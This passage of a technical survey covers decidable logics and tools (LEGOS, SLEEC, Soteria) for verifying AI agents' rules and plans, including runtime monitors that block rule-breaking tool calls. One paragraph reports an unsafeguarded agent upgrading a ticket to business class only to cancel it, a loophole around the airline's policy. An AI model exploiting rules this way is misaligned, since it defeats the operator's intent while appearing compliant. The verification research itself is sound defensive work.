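*Paxos Made EPR* (Padon, Losa and colleagues, 2017) describes a simple test for larger sets of rules. An arrow goes from one sort to another whenever a function takes the first and returns the second, or whenever a "there exists" over the second sort stands inside a "for all" over the first. If no path of arrows leads back to its starting point, the formulas are *stratified*, so they generate finitely many terms and their satisfiability is decidable. A1 adds an arrow from refunds to people, which creates no loop, but A4 adds one from people to people, which does. Loops can also pass through several sorts. If the shop added a rule that every person on the staff has requested some refund, the new arrow from people to refunds would form a loop with A1's arrow.

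The result depends on which sorts the author chooses. If approvals were tool calls, and every tool call needed an approval, A1 would cause the same problem as A4.

### Four decidable fragments

Four other well-studied fragments restrict the formulas in different ways. The prover's entire input, the rules together with the negated constraint, must satisfy the fragment's restriction.

| Fragment | Restriction | A rule that fits | A rule that does not | Worst-case cost |
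|---|---|---|---|---|
| Bernays–Schönfinkel | No functions, and every ∃ comes before every ∀ | Whoever approves anything is a manager (A2) | Every manager has a supervisor who is a manager (A4) | NEXPTIME-complete |
| One-place predicates | No functions and no relations between objects | No manager is an AI (A3) | Whoever approves anything is a manager (A2) | NEXPTIME-complete |
| Two variables | No functions, and only two variable names | Every manager has a supervisor who is a manager (A4) | A supervisor's supervisor also counts as one's supervisor | NEXPTIME-complete |
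| Guarded | No functions, and a guard for every quantifier | Anyone to whom an agent sends a file has clearance for it | Every manager can see every refund | 2EXPTIME-complete |

A guard is an atomic statement that contains all the free variables of the formula it introduces. In ∀a ∀d ∀p (Sent(a, d, p) → Cleared(p, d)), the guard is Sent(a, d, p). The rule that every manager can see every refund has no guard, because neither Manager(p) nor Refund(r) contains both variables, but it does fit the two-variable fragment.

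A problem is in EXPTIME if a computer can solve it in time that grows exponentially with input length. NEXPTIME allows the computer to guess a solution and then check it in exponential time. In 2EXPTIME, the exponent itself may grow exponentially. "Complete" means that the problem is among the hardest in its class. Kieroński, Rudolph and Šimkus (2026) note in *The Triguarded Fragment* that the guarded fragment's complexity falls to EXPTIME if the number of places in each predicate has a fixed limit. Agent policies rarely need a predicate with more than four or five places.

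All four fragments have the *finite model property*, meaning that if a set of formulas is satisfiable, some finite structure satisfies it. For each fragment one can also calculate how large this structure needs to be, which is impossible for first-order logic in general. A Bernays–Schönfinkel formula needs no more objects than it has constants and existential quantifiers (or one object, if it has neither). With k one-place predicates and no equality, there are only 2^k kinds of object, and one of each kind is enough. If a model builder tries every structure up to the limit and none satisfies the formulas, it can therefore stop and report that no model exists.

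A1 to A4, G1 and G2 use only two variables and can all be written with guards, so they fall within both the two-variable fragment and the guarded fragment. A decision procedure for either fragment will always determine whether A1 to A4 entail G2, the question on which unrestricted resolution searched forever.

None of the four fragments can express all the rules of the shop with an endless chain of supervisors. Bernays–Schönfinkel allows the rule that a supervisor's supervisor is also one's supervisor, but not A4, while the two-variable and guarded fragments allow A4 but not that rule. The shop's rules and the negation of G2 are true together only in infinite structures, so no fragment with the finite model property could contain them all.

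Kieroński and colleagues combine the two-variable and guarded fragments by requiring guards only for subformulas with three or more free variables. The combined logic has the finite model property only if the use of equality is restricted. With unrestricted equality it is undecidable, although both original fragments are decidable with equality.

Worst-case complexity is a poor guide to how hard a typical policy is to check. In a language without functions, a clause with v variables and c constants has at most c^v instances. *Spanning Matrices via Satisfiability Solving* (2024) notes this bound in its proof that a search in such a language terminates. With a hundred constants, a rule with two variables has ten thousand instances, which a computer can handle easily, but a rule with six has a trillion. The number of variables in the longest rule can therefore matter more than the number of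 rules.

### The same rule as a goal and as a premise

The airline's rule that an earlier check must precede every cancellation has this shape, leaving out the booking and the result:

∀c (Cancel(c) → ∃d (FlownCheck(d) ∧ Before(d, c)))

Suppose an engineer wants to prove that a gateway guarantees a flown check before every cancellation. The prover negates this rule and assumes that some cancellation has no earlier check: ∃c (Cancel(c) ∧ ∀d (FlownCheck(d) → ¬Before(d, c))). A constant is enough to name that cancellation, and the formula has the Bernays–Schönfinkel form.

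Using the rule as a premise to prove something else requires a Skolem function h, where h(c) is the check that came before cancellation c. If cancellations and checks share a single sort for tool calls, h can be applied to its own output, giving h(c), h(h(c)) and so on. Making them separate sorts prevents this, because h then maps cancellations to checks and no function maps checks back to cancellations.

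Other rules are easier to handle as premises than as goals. "Some manager approved every refund" has the form ∃p ∀r. As a premise, it only introduces a constant for that manager. As a goal, it is negated to "for every manager there is a refund they did not approve", which introduces a function from people to refunds. Together with f, this function forms a loop, so adding the negated goal to a decidable set of rules can make the set undecidable.

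Rules whose only quantifiers are "for all" at the front, such as A2, A3 and G2, cause no trouble as premises, because they need no Skolem functions, or as goals, because they introduce only constants.

### Making resolution stop

A general-purpose prover can also serve as a decision procedure for some fragments if it restricts its inferences. Zheng and Schmidt (2020), in *Deciding the Loosely Guarded Fragment and Querying Its Horn Fragment Using Resolution*, note that a resolution search can run forever if its clauses keep gaining literals or its terms keep nesting more deeply. Both happen less often if the prover ranks the literals in each clause and resolves only on the highest one. With a suitable ranking, the calculus remains refutationally complete, so if the search ends without finding a contradiction, the clauses are satisfiable.

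The Knuth–Bendix ordering can supply the ranking. *Term Ordering Diagrams* (Hajdu, Coutelier and colleagues, 2025) gives the exact definition. When every symbol has weight 1, an expression ranks above another if it is heavier whatever terms replace the variables. If the weights are equal, the expression whose leading symbol has higher precedence ranks higher. If the leading symbols are also the same, the first pair of differing arguments determines the ranking. For literals, the prover ignores the negation sign, except that ¬A ranks just above A.

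Here are the clauses for G2 with A4 added, where AI has higher precedence than Manager. The highest literal in each clause is in bold.

1. ¬Refund(r) ∨ **Approved(f(r), r)**, from A1
2. **¬Approved(p, r)** ∨ Manager(p), from A2
3. ¬Manager(p) ∨ **¬AI(p)**, from A3
4. **Refund(k)**, from the negation of G2
5. **Requested(m, k)**, also from the negation of G2
6. **Approved(m, k)**, also from the negation of G2
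7. ¬Manager(p) ∨ **Manager(g(p))**, from A4
8. ¬Manager(p) ∨ **Supervises(g(p), p)**, also from A4

In clause 2, Approved(p, r) is heavier than Manager(p) because it also contains r. In clause 3, the weights are equal and the precedence decides. The prover can now make only two inferences:

9. ¬Refund(r) ∨ **Manager(f(r))**, from clauses 1 and 2
10. **Manager(m)**, from clauses 2 and 6

The search then stops. The endless search began when the prover resolved Manager(m) with ¬Manager(p) in clause 7 to get Manager(g(m)). That step is no longer allowed, because Manager(g(p)) has one more symbol than Manager(p) and so ranks higher. No other clause has ¬Manager as its highest literal. With the opposite precedence, Manager above AI, the prover would derive three more clauses and then also stop.

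None of the ten clauses is empty, which confirms that A1 to A4 do not entail G2. In the small countermodel given earlier, where the manager m approves their own request and supervises themselves, f(k) and g(m) are both m. If the shop forbids people to supervise themselves, a countermodel can instead use two managers who supervise each other.

De Nivelle developed a resolution procedure that decides every formula in the guarded fragment. Every clause with variables has a guard that contains all its variables, which stops clauses from growing, and the procedure's ordering stops terms from nesting ever more deeply. With a fixed set of symbols, only finitely many different clauses are possible, so the procedure always terminates.

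Zheng and Schmidt's procedure covers a larger fragment, in which a guard can be a conjunction of several atomic statements. This fragment can express "until", as in "the account stays locked until a human has answered", but it cannot express that "earlier than" is transitive.

### Lithium

Halpern and Weissman's undecidability results suggest two obvious restrictions on permission policies, which are to exclude functions and to allow only the quantifier "for all". They prove that the question "May s do a?" is decidable when both restrictions apply. If the number of arguments each predicate takes is also limited, the question belongs to the second level of the *polynomial hierarchy*, which contains questions of the form "for every X, is there a Y such that …?", where X and Y are short and the final check is quick.

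In this case, X is a structure with no more objects than the formulas have constants. Larger structures can be ignored because a rule whose only quantifiers are "for all" stays true when the objects that no constant names are removed. Y is a choice of values for the variables that shows a rule fails in X, unless the permission already holds in X.

All known algorithms for such questions take exponential time in the worst case. Even when the environment contains only plain facts, a single policy can encode a problem known to be hard, deciding whether some route through a network visits every point exactly once (the Hamiltonian path problem). But that policy needs one variable for each point in the network, and no ordinary policy has that many.

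Halpern and Weissman wanted quick answers without giving up functions, so their language *Lithium* restricts how rules can interact. Each policy has the form "if all these literals hold, then the action is permitted" (or forbidden), and general facts about the environment have a similar form. Lithium imposes two further conditions.

The more important condition is that Lithium allows at most one *bipolar* literal in each clause. A literal is bipolar if it unifies with the negation of another literal in the rules, so that resolution could use it to combine two rules. Combining two clauses removes the bipolar literal from each, so the result can't combine with any other rule. The search among the rules therefore ends after one round, with at most one conclusion for each pair of clauses.

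The remaining condition is that no rule may have an equation as a possible conclusion, though facts may include some equations, such as "Alice is Ms Jones".

The fastest case has no bipolar literals, no equality and no general facts, and every variable in a policy also appears in its conclusion. A program can then examine each policy separately. If |E|, |P| and |q| are the lengths of the facts, the policies and the permission being checked, the time is at most proportional to (|E| + |P| · |q|) · log |E|. This is almost linear, so a policy twice as long takes about twice as long to check.

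For Lithium in general, the time grows with the square of the length of the rules. It also contains a factor of m^(2k), where m is the number of terms in the facts and k is the largest number of variables in any clause that are not fixed by the clause's conclusion about permission. Halpern and Weissman expect k to be below three in practice and consider the time reasonable. With a thousand terms and k = 2, however, the factor is a trillion. It shrinks to m if no literal contains more than one such variable.

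They tried to write three bodies of real rules in Lithium: their collection of library policies, large parts of the American Privacy Rule on medical records, and the part of the US Code that determines who is eligible for Social Security. All of them fit, but some only after rewriting:

- **Existential conditions.** "Anyone accompanied by a librarian may enter the stacks" seems to need "there exists". It is equivalent to "for all x and y, if y is a librarian who accompanies x, then x may enter the stacks", so the rewriting changes nothing.
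- **Definitions.** A video store allows adult members to contact its helpdesk, and other rules define "adult" in two ways and "member" in three. Both words are bipolar in the first rule. Replacing them with their definitions turns one rule into six. The legal texts usually had fewer than three defined words in a rule and fewer than five clauses for each.
- **Thresholds.** "If two people blackball Alice, she may not join the club" depends on whether two names refer to the same person. Lithium can express it only if the environment stores the number of objectors instead of their names. An agent rule that requires two different managers to approve a payment needs the same treatment, and the proof then relies on whatever program does the counting.
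- **Permissions mixed with prohibitions.** "People may smoke if and only if they are over eighteen" produces two policies in which every literal is bipolar. A program can often analyse the permissions and the prohibitions separately, after someone adds the facts that follow from combining them. Halpern and Weissman suspect that this works for most policies but had not checked it extensively.

This is good evidence that people write many rules in a simple form, but weaker evidence about speed, because Halpern and Weissman prove limits on the running time but report no measurements. Lithium answers only questions about permission, so it can't check whether the shop's rules guarantee G1, that every refund has an approver who is not an AI.

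### Which agent rules have to change

Lithium excludes a rule that developers of agents may well want, which is that whoever receives a delegated task may do what the delegating agent was allowed to do. Halpern and Weissman give the example that if someone may play, so may their boss. The predicate Permitted occurs both as a condition and as a conclusion, so the clause has two bipolar literals, and resolution can produce longer and longer clauses about the boss's boss and so on. The rule has no functions, though, so it fits the Bernays–Schönfinkel fragment, where the question is decidable but may take much longer to answer.

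Rules about the order of tool calls can fit a logic in which the prover always answers, even when they fall outside the four fragments in the table. None of the four allows the full airline rule, which has a function for the booking, an equation and a "there exists" inside a "for all". The rule can still be stratified if cancellations, checks, bookings and times are separate sorts. Before(d, c) becomes time(d) < time(c), and the laws of ordering, which need only "for all", apply to times. The arrows run from cancellations to checks, and from both to bookings and times, so there is no loop.

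"After every failed call, the agent makes another call" creates a loop, because the new call may fail too. Chains of supervisors and of delegated tasks have the same structure. Padon and colleagues propose replacing the "there exists" that causes the loop with a new predicate. For A4, this could be HasBoss(p), with rules that make it true of every manager and of anyone a manager supervises. The rules omit the converse, that anyone with this property has a supervisor who is a manager, because it would bring g back.

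The new rules are weaker than A4, so anything a prover derives from them is still guaranteed, but some conclusions are lost. For example, A2, A3 and A4 entail that everyone who approves a refund has a supervisor who is not an AI. With the new rules in place of A4, this no longer follows, because a structure can label a manager HasBoss without containing any boss. The loss is acceptable for some complex systems. Padon and colleagues verified Paxos, a protocol that lets unreliable computers agree on a value, and several of its variants with the same two extra predicates. Other researchers had conjectured that decidable logics were too restrictive to be useful.

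They also limit the size of one sort. If we assume the shop has at most ten people, the arrow from people to people no longer matters, and the number of refunds can remain unlimited. The answer then covers only shops with up to ten people. Some tools accept the difficult formulas anyway. *Solving Set Constraints with Comprehensions and Bounded Quantifiers* (Mohamed, Feng and colleagues, 2025) applies one such solver to normative requirements. It takes rules of the form ∀∃ but isn't guaranteed to stop.

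*Decidability Results for Fragments of First-Order Logic via a Symbolic Model Property* (Elad and Shoham, 2026) allows one sort to feed itself even when every countermodel is infinite. The result concerns rules in which this sort has an ordering, such as the ranks in an organisation. The shop with the endless chain of supervisors meets the paper's conditions if it adds the rule that, of any two people who supervise the same person, one supervises the other. A countermodel to G2 then has managers numbered 0, 1, 2 and so on, each supervising everyone with a lower number, and manager 0 requests and approves a refund.

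This structure is infinite but has a short description: g(n) is n + 1, and "supervises" means "has a higher number". Elad and Shoham prove that every satisfiable set of formulas in their fragment has a model that can be described in a similar way, with integers or strings of symbols, and that a program can check any such description. Searching for a proof and for a description at the same time therefore always produces an answer. However, the fragment allows no relation between two members of the self-feeding sort except the ordering. The shop could keep "approved", because it relates a person to a refund, but would have to drop a rule about which manager covers for which.

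## Checkers built for agent rules and what they found

Several research groups have built checkers for the rules of robots and software agents. The tools described here translate the rules into a decidable logic, look only for finite violations, or test one record of an agent's actions at a time. None of them runs a general refutation prover like Vampire on unrestricted first-order rules.

### Two robots in a hospital

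Furbach, Schon and Stolzenburg (2015), in *Automated Reasoning for Robot Ethics*, came closest to using a general prover. Their example, which they took from earlier work on robot ethics, has two surgery robots. Robot 1 can end a patient's life support, and robot 2 can delay the delivery of pain medication. The hospital chooses among four codes:

- **J:** robot 1 ought to end life support.
- **J\*:** the same as J, and robot 2 ought to delay the medication.
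- **O:** robot 2 ought not to delay the medication.
- **O\*:** the same as O, and robot 1 ought not to end life support.

Four more formulas rate the possible outcomes. The worst is that life support ends and the medication comes late, and the best is that neither happens. The hospital wants to know which code guarantees the best outcome.

Furbach and colleagues write the codes in standard deontic logic, the logic of obligation described earlier. In this logic, "Robot 2 ought not to delay the medication" means that robot 2 does not delay it in any ideal situation, one where everyone does what they ought to do. A first-order formula can express this with a "for all" over situations: ∀w (Ideal(v, w) → ¬Delay(w)), where v is the actual situation.

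To test O\*, the prover Hyper assumes that O\* is in force and that the outcome in some ideal situation is not the best one. This leads to a contradiction, because under O\* neither robot acts in that situation, and the rating formulas then make its outcome the best one. Code O fails the same test because it allows robot 1 to end life support. Hyper confirmed that only O\* guarantees the best outcome. The proof took 2.6 seconds, about as long as with Pellet, a more specialised program.

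Standard deontic logic assumes that there is always at least one ideal situation, written ∀v ∃w Ideal(v, w). This formula has the same shape as the shop's rule A4, that every manager has a supervisor, so an ordinary search could keep generating new situations. Hyper avoids this because the codes translate into a *description logic*, a decidable logic for classes of objects and the relations between them, and Hyper has a decision procedure for that logic.

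The example is small enough to solve by hand with a four-row table. Furbach and colleagues also propose using Hyper to check whether large codes are consistent, which would be more useful. But they use the version of deontic logic in which the data-protection rules discussed earlier became contradictory. The surgery codes avoid that problem because they contain no duties that arise when someone breaks another duty.

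### Norms in near-English

Researchers in Toronto, York and elsewhere have applied logical checking to much larger sets of rules. They use a language called SLEEC, short for "social, legal, ethical, empathetic and cultural", in which lawyers, ethicists and doctors can write norms for autonomous systems. Here is a rule for a robot that helps people get dressed:

> when OpenCurtainRequest then OpenCurtain within 30 minutes unless underDressed

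OpenCurtainRequest and OpenCurtain are events. The word underDressed is a *measure*, a value that the robot can observe at any time. Feng, Townsend and colleagues (2024), in *Analyzing and Debugging Normative Requirements via Satisfiability Checking*, translate such rules into first-order logic. In slightly simplified notation, the curtain rule becomes:

∀c (OpenCurtainRequest(c) ∧ ¬UnderDressed(time(c)) → ∃d (OpenCurtain(d) ∧ time(c) ≤ time(d) ≤ time(c) + 30))

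The variables stand for *relational objects*. These are records of events with attributes such as a time, much like the tool calls in the airline rules. Feng and colleagues look for five kinds of fault:

- **Redundancy.** Suppose the robot must signal as soon as it receives a request, unless the user is underdressed, and must open the curtains within 20 minutes of signalling. The 30-minute rule then adds nothing.
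- **Vacuous conflict.** If another rule forbids opening the curtains for 40 minutes after any request, every request that triggers the 30-minute rule leads to a violation.
- **Restrictiveness.** After a user falls, the robot must call for support within 10 minutes and leave the user within 15 minutes of the call. It therefore cannot stay for half an hour, even if its designers want it to.
- **Insufficiency.** The rules allow something that they should prevent.
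- **Situational conflict.** Two rules clash only in certain circumstances. For example, a call for support requires the robot to open the curtains within 40 minutes. Ten minutes later, another event triggers a rule against opening them for 30 minutes, which is all the time that was left.

The first four are questions about satisfiability, like those about the shop's policy. A rule has a vacuous conflict, for instance, if the full set of rules is unsatisfiable when combined with an event that triggers that rule.

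An earlier tool, SLEECVAL, considers only two rules at a time. It would miss the redundancy in the curtain example, which takes three rules.

Situational conflicts are harder to find because the checker must show that, from some situation, every possible continuation breaks a rule. Feng and colleagues search for one common pattern, in which the rules require an event within some period but forbid it throughout that period. Every conflict found this way is real, but the method misses others, so finding none does not prove that the rules never conflict.

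### How the LEGOS solver searches

All these questions go to a solver called LEGOS. Feng, Marsso and colleagues built it to test whether a system's requirements guarantee that it will obey a law (*Early Verification of Legal Compliance via Bounded Satisfiability Checking*, 2022). Like a refutation prover, LEGOS takes the requirements together with the negation of the legal rule. If both can be satisfied together, the solution is an example of how the system could break the law.

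In one of their examples, a health-data law forbids access to information that is out of date. A data centre has three requirements:

1. Nobody reads a record until at least 15 days after its collection.
2. Nobody updates a record within a week of its collection or last update.
3. Anyone who reads a value must read one that the centre collected or updated within the past week.

LEGOS finds that these requirements still allow a violation, because the centre can collect the same record twice. Suppose it collects a patient's address on day 1, updates it on day 20, collects a new address on day 22, and on day 23 reads the address from day 20. This satisfies all three requirements, although the address it reads is out of date. Adding a fourth requirement that forbids collecting a record again prevents this violation. Any value that someone reads must then come from an update in the past week,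 and requirement 2 rules out a more recent update.

LEGOS relies on Z3, an *SMT solver*. Such a program tests whether formulas are satisfiable when some symbols have a fixed meaning, such as + and < for numbers. SMT solvers are fast on formulas without quantifiers but may answer "unknown" when quantifiers occur. LEGOS therefore removes the quantifiers before it calls Z3. It starts with a small collection of possible events and writes two versions of the problem:

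- In the strict version, no other events exist. If Z3 finds a solution, it is a genuine violation.
- In the lenient version, further events may exist and supply whatever a "there exists" requires. If Z3 shows that even this version has no solution, no collection of events of any size violates the legal rule.

If only the lenient version has a solution, LEGOS works out which events were missing, adds them and tries again.

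This loop may never end. One example is the rule "after every failed call, the agent makes another call" in a system where every call fails. Once the agent has made a call, no finite record satisfies the rule, but each time the loop adds events, one more seems to be enough. LEGOS counts only finite records as solutions, which is reasonable because every real log is finite. But Trakhtenbrot's theorem shows that no program can confirm every first-order statement that holds in all finite structures.

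Feng, Marsso and colleagues therefore let the user limit the number of events. If LEGOS reaches the limit without finding a violation, it returns "bounded-UNSAT", meaning that no violation exists with that many events or fewer. They limit events but not dates or values, because laws often refer to periods of several years.

### From a proof to an explanation

If a rule turns out to be redundant, its author will want to know why. LEGOS gets the explanation from its proof. Suppose one rule requires event B within 10 minutes of event A, and another requires B within 20 minutes of A if some condition P holds. To show that the 20-minute rule is redundant, LEGOS assumes that someone breaks it:

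1. Every A has a B within 10 minutes, from the 10-minute rule.
2. Some A, at which P holds, has no B within 20 minutes, from the assumption.
3. Call this event a.
4. By step 1, some event b of type B happens within 10 minutes of a.
5. By step 2, b does not happen within 20 minutes of a, which contradicts step 4.

Naming a and b works much like introducing Skolem functions in a refutation prover. LEGOS then traces each step back to the words it came from. The proof uses both events and both deadlines, but never P, so LEGOS highlights everything in the two rules except P. The author can see that changing P would not make the 20-minute rule useful.

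The recorded steps also help catch solver mistakes. Anyone can check a violation reported by LEGOS against the rules, but an "unsatisfiable" result on its own gives them nothing to check. *Diagnosis via Proofs of Unsatisfiability for First-Order Logic with Relational Objects* (Feng, Marsso and Chechik, 2024) therefore defines a proof format and a checker that verifies each step and drops any the proof does not need.

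### What the checks found in 233 rules

Feng, Townsend and colleagues tested their method on nine systems, including a dressing robot, a drone that treats tree diseases, a hospital triage system and a monitor for drivers' attention. Eight people, among them an ethicist, a lawyer, a philosopher, a psychologist and engineers, wrote 233 rules for these systems. They also reviewed their own rules by hand before running the tool.

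The tool still found 38 cases of insufficiency, 20 situational conflicts, 8 redundant rules and 2 cases where the rules were too restrictive. It also flagged 6 concerns that the rule writers dismissed. It found no vacuous conflicts, probably because the manual review had removed them. Checking each system took less than a minute on a laptop.

These figures add up to 68 faults, but the paper's abstract gives 62. *LEGOS-SLEEC* (Kolyakov, Marsso and colleagues, 2025), which describes a later version of the tool, gives 40 for the same number of rules. Even by the lowest count, careful rule writers had missed dozens of problems.

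The situational conflicts are the best argument for checking rules by machine. Each involved two or three rules and typically depended on two or three of the 20 to 33 measures that the system could observe, a combination that people reading through the rules are unlikely to notice. Eight of the 20 conflicts were in the rules for the driver monitor.

The cases of insufficiency depended more on human judgement. Someone had to write down an undesirable event before the tool could show that the rules allowed it. In one case, the authors had to discuss whether it was bad for patients to disconnect the sensors that monitor their health. A solver cannot answer that question or find a harm that nobody has described. Most repairs added a rule (60%) or refined one (23%).

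The people who wrote the rules also co-wrote the paper, though they did not help develop the tool. They may have been more patient with it than ordinary users would be.

Some users found the explanations too long, because the tool listed the value of every measure at every moment for each conflict. Kolyakov and colleagues changed it to show only the measures that the conflicting rules mention, which removed more than 80% of the values. They tested both versions with a doctor, a psychologist, a philosopher and a software engineer. All four worked faster with the new version, but each used the two versions on different problems, so this is only weak evidence of an improvement.

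### What happened when other methods tried the same problems

LEGOS is a custom program, and its developers wondered whether they could simplify it by giving the quantified formulas directly to an existing solver. Mohamed and colleagues tested this with the SMT solvers Z3 and cvc5 on 1,362 SLEEC problems, allowing 20 seconds for each.

| Method | Satisfiable problems solved | Unsatisfiable problems solved | No answer |
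|---|---|---|---|
| LEGOS, which calls Z3 | 1,204 | 158 | 0 |
| Z3 with ordinary quantifiers | 282 | 158 | 922 |
| cvc5 with ordinary quantifiers | 249 | 73 | 1,040 |
| cvc5 with sets, trying one instance after another | 0 | 147 | 1,215 |
| cvc5 with sets, looking for finite models | 486 | 1 | 875 |
| cvc5 with filters on sets | 1,189 | 138 | 35 |

With ordinary quantifiers, Z3 solved every unsatisfiable problem but fewer than a quarter of the satisfiable ones, as one would expect from semi-decidability. When cvc5 searched for finite models, it solved hundreds of satisfiable problems but only one unsatisfiable problem.

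The method in the last row avoids quantifiers by using a *filter*, which keeps only the members of a finite set that meet a condition. "Every refund has an approver" becomes "filtering the set of refunds for those with an approver returns the whole set". "Some refund has an approver" becomes "the filtered set is not empty". Mohamed and colleagues prove that the solver always finishes if the filter conditions do not mention sets.

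Many SLEEC rules break that restriction, because "for every request there is a response" puts one filter inside another. Cvc5 still solved all but 35 of the problems. On those 35 it kept generating new objects, much as the prover did with the shop's chain of supervisors. The paper describes all 35 as unsatisfiable, but its table implies that 15 of them are satisfiable.

Running two solvers on the same problems also exposed several bugs in the translation from SLEEC to logic, because the solvers' answers sometimes disagreed. In one case, the translation mishandled variables with the same name, which can change the meaning of a formula. A correct proof of the wrongly translated rule would not have revealed the error. The comparison led to several rounds of corrections in both SLEEC and cvc5.

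### Checking an agent's plan before it acts

SLEEC tools examine rules before anyone builds or deploys the system. Soteria, the system by He and colleagues that includes the airline rules discussed earlier, also examines a particular agent's plans. For each request, a language model writes a plan in a small programming language, specifying which tools to call, in what order and under what conditions. Before the agent calls any tool, Soteria tries to prove that every possible execution of the plan obeys the rules.

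Suppose a customer wants to cancel a reservation. The model's plan is to look up the reservation, calculate how long ago the customer booked, and cancel if this was within 24 hours. The rules also require a check that the customer has not yet flown any part of the trip, which the plan leaves out. Soteria detects the omission as follows:

1. It adds imaginary logs to the plan, one for cancellations and one for flown checks. Each log entry has a step number, the inputs and the result.
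2. It follows every path through the plan and adds an entry wherever the plan calls one of these tools.
3. At the end of each path, it states the rule as a claim about the logs: every entry in the cancellation log has an earlier entry in the flown-check log, for the same reservation and with the result "true".
4. On the path that cancels, the cancellation log has one entry and the flown-check log has none, so the claim is false.

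Claims of this kind are called *verification conditions*. Soteria passes them to Dafny, a program verifier that uses Z3, with a limit of ten seconds for each state of the plan. It also uses Dafny to check that each call meets the tool's requirements and that the plan can't get stuck. If a proof fails, the language model receives an explanation and can revise the plan up to eight times.

He and colleagues measured how often this succeeds with one small model, GPT-5.4-mini, on airline tasks. With access to a library of verified plans for standard procedures such as refunds, the model produced a verified plan in 65 of 68 attempts, about half of them without revision. It succeeded in only 38 of 60 attempts when it had to write each plan from scratch. The three failures with the library were syntax errors, so the prover's limits were not the main obstacle in this test.

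### Why the agents broke no rules

Because the agent may depart from a verified plan, Soteria also has a monitor that checks each call before it happens. The monitor needs no theorem proving. It adds the proposed call to the record so far, tests the rules on the extended record, and blocks the call if it would break a rule.

He and colleagues tested Soteria on 207 airline, retail and office tasks with four language models. No agent using Soteria broke any of the formal rules. They also tested agents with no safeguards and agents with three other systems, one of which uses a language model to judge each call. None of these obeyed all the rules in more than 93% of the tasks, for any combination of model and task set.

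The monitor accounted for most of the reduction in violations. On the airline tasks, GPT-5.4-mini broke rules 13 times with unverified plans. Verification reduced this to 10, adding the library raised it to 12, and the monitor brought it to zero. The corresponding counts for Gemini 3 Flash were 27, 24, 22 and zero. The zeros are expected, because the monitor enforces the same formulas that the researchers use to count violations.

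The agents also may not always have respected the airline's intentions. The policy allows business-class customers to cancel, so in one task an agent without safeguards upgraded a customer's ticket to business class and then cancelled it. He and colleagues consider this a workaround that the policy does not permit, but neither of their two cancellation formulas excludes it. An agent that upgraded the ticket, looked up the reservation again, confirmed that the customer had not flown and then cancelled would satisfy both.

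An agent can also obey every rule while completing few tasks. Soteria's agents succeeded in only 9% to 19% of cases on the office tasks, although this was better than the alternatives. The benefit was much larger for a strong model on airline tasks, where Claude Opus 4.6 completed 88% without a violation, compared with 56% under the best alternative. The advantage is less certain for GPT-5.4-mini. In five further runs with only three revisions allowed, it averaged 51%, compared with 48% under the best alternative, and the margins of error overlap.

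### One record or every possible record

The monitor always reaches an answer because a record is finite. Each quantifier ("for all" or "there exists") is a loop through the record, so checking a rule with q quantifiers against a record of n calls means testing at most n^q combinations. For example, a program can test the airline rule on a record of 100 calls by comparing each cancellation with each earlier check, which takes at most 10,000 comparisons.

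Proving that an agent will never break the rule means covering every record of calls it could produce, and there may be infinitely many. An agent that runs in a loop and can store two whole numbers of any size can imitate the two-counter machines described earlier, so no general procedure can determine whether such an agent will ever break the rule. Checking a given record is still quick.

Soteria avoids this difficulty by rejecting plans with loops, so that every plan ends after a limited number of steps. This rules out procedures such as "try again until the payment goes through". Even without loops, the plan has to work for all possible bookings, amounts and dates, and He and colleagues acknowledge that the prover may fail to finish.

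A monitor has a different weakness. It can't look ahead, so it would allow each step towards a situational conflict, as with the curtains, until both acting and waiting broke a rule. It also can't force an agent to read a file back after writing it.

The tools also differ in what they do when they have no answer:

| Tool | What an answer covers | What happens without one |
|---|---|---|
| Hyper, on deontic codes | Every ideal situation | The procedure always answers, given enough time |
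| LEGOS | Every finite record | It reports that there is no violation up to a given number of events |
| cvc5 with filters | Every finite record | It runs out of time or answers "unknown" |
| Soteria's plan check | Every way of carrying out one plan | The model revises the plan, and the agent eventually uses the best one available |
| Soteria's monitor | The record so far and the next call | It always answers |

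Soteria lets an agent follow an unverified plan, but it warns the agent about the rules it could not verify, and the monitor still checks every call. For tasks where mistakes have serious consequences, Soteria has a strict mode that runs only fully verified plans and blocks every call that the current step does not allow. This is a version of "deny unless proved", and it can block harmless requests. If a customer who is cancelling one reservation asks the agent to look up another, strict mode blocks the lookup, even though it would break no rule.

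## Checking what the agent does over unlimited steps

Soteria rejects plans with loops, so every plan it verifies ends after a limited number of steps. But many agents run in loops, such as a support agent that may handle one ticket after another for months. To prove that such an agent never breaks a rule, someone has to describe how the agent and its surroundings can change, then show that no sequence of changes, however long, leads to a state the rule forbids. A refutation prover can work on such a description, but a contradiction now proves that the agent is *unsafe*, and if the agent is safe, the search may never end.

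### Reachability as clauses

A *transition system* describes the states a system can be in, the states it can start in, and the steps from one state to another. For the refund agent, a state could record which refunds customers have asked for, which ones a human has approved and which ones the agent has paid. Let Reach(v) mean that the system can get into state v. Three clauses express the safety question:

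- ¬Start(v) ∨ Reach(v): the system can get into every starting state.
- ¬Reach(v) ∨ ¬Step(v, w) ∨ Reach(w): if it can get into v, and a step leads from v to w, it can get into w.
- ¬Reach(v) ∨ ¬Bad(v): it cannot get into a bad state.

Further formulas describe the starting states, the possible steps and the bad states. If the agent can reach a bad state, a prover can derive a contradiction by following the steps that lead there. The developers can read those steps off the derivation and replay them.

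If the agent can't get into a bad state, the clauses are satisfiable, because the real states form a model in which Reach is true of exactly the states the agent can get into. Proving safety therefore means showing that clauses are satisfiable, which no program can do in every case.

If a system has any bad states, we can't avoid this by asking the prover to derive "no bad state is reachable" from the first two clauses. The clauses make some states reachable but exclude none, so both hold in a structure where Reach is true of every state.

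### A model with two objects

Suppose a payment agent starts with no open transactions, and each transfer opens two at once, a debit and a credit. The shop forbids any state with exactly one open transaction, since money would have left one account without being on its way to another. Let R(x) mean that the agent can get into a state with x open transactions, and let s(x) be the number after x:

1. R(0)
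2. ¬R(x) ∨ R(s(s(x)))
3. ¬R(s(0))

A prover that works forwards from the start derives R(s(s(0))), then R(s(s(s(s(0))))), and so on. None of these clauses contradicts clause 3, so the search never ends.

A finite model builder settles the question almost immediately. One object is too few, because 0 and s(0) would be the same object and clauses 1 and 3 would contradict each other. Two objects, *a* and *b*, are enough. Let 0 be *a*, let s swap the two objects, and let R be true of *a* only. Clause 1 is true because 0 is *a*, and R is true of *a*. Clause 2 is true because applying s twice returns the same object. Clause 3 is true because s(0) is *b*, and R is not true of *b*.

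This structure proves that the agent is safe even though it has only two objects and the real agent can have any even number of open transactions. If the agent could reach a state with one open transaction, clauses 1 and 2 would entail R(s(0)), so R(s(0)) would be true in every structure that satisfies those clauses, but it is false in this one.

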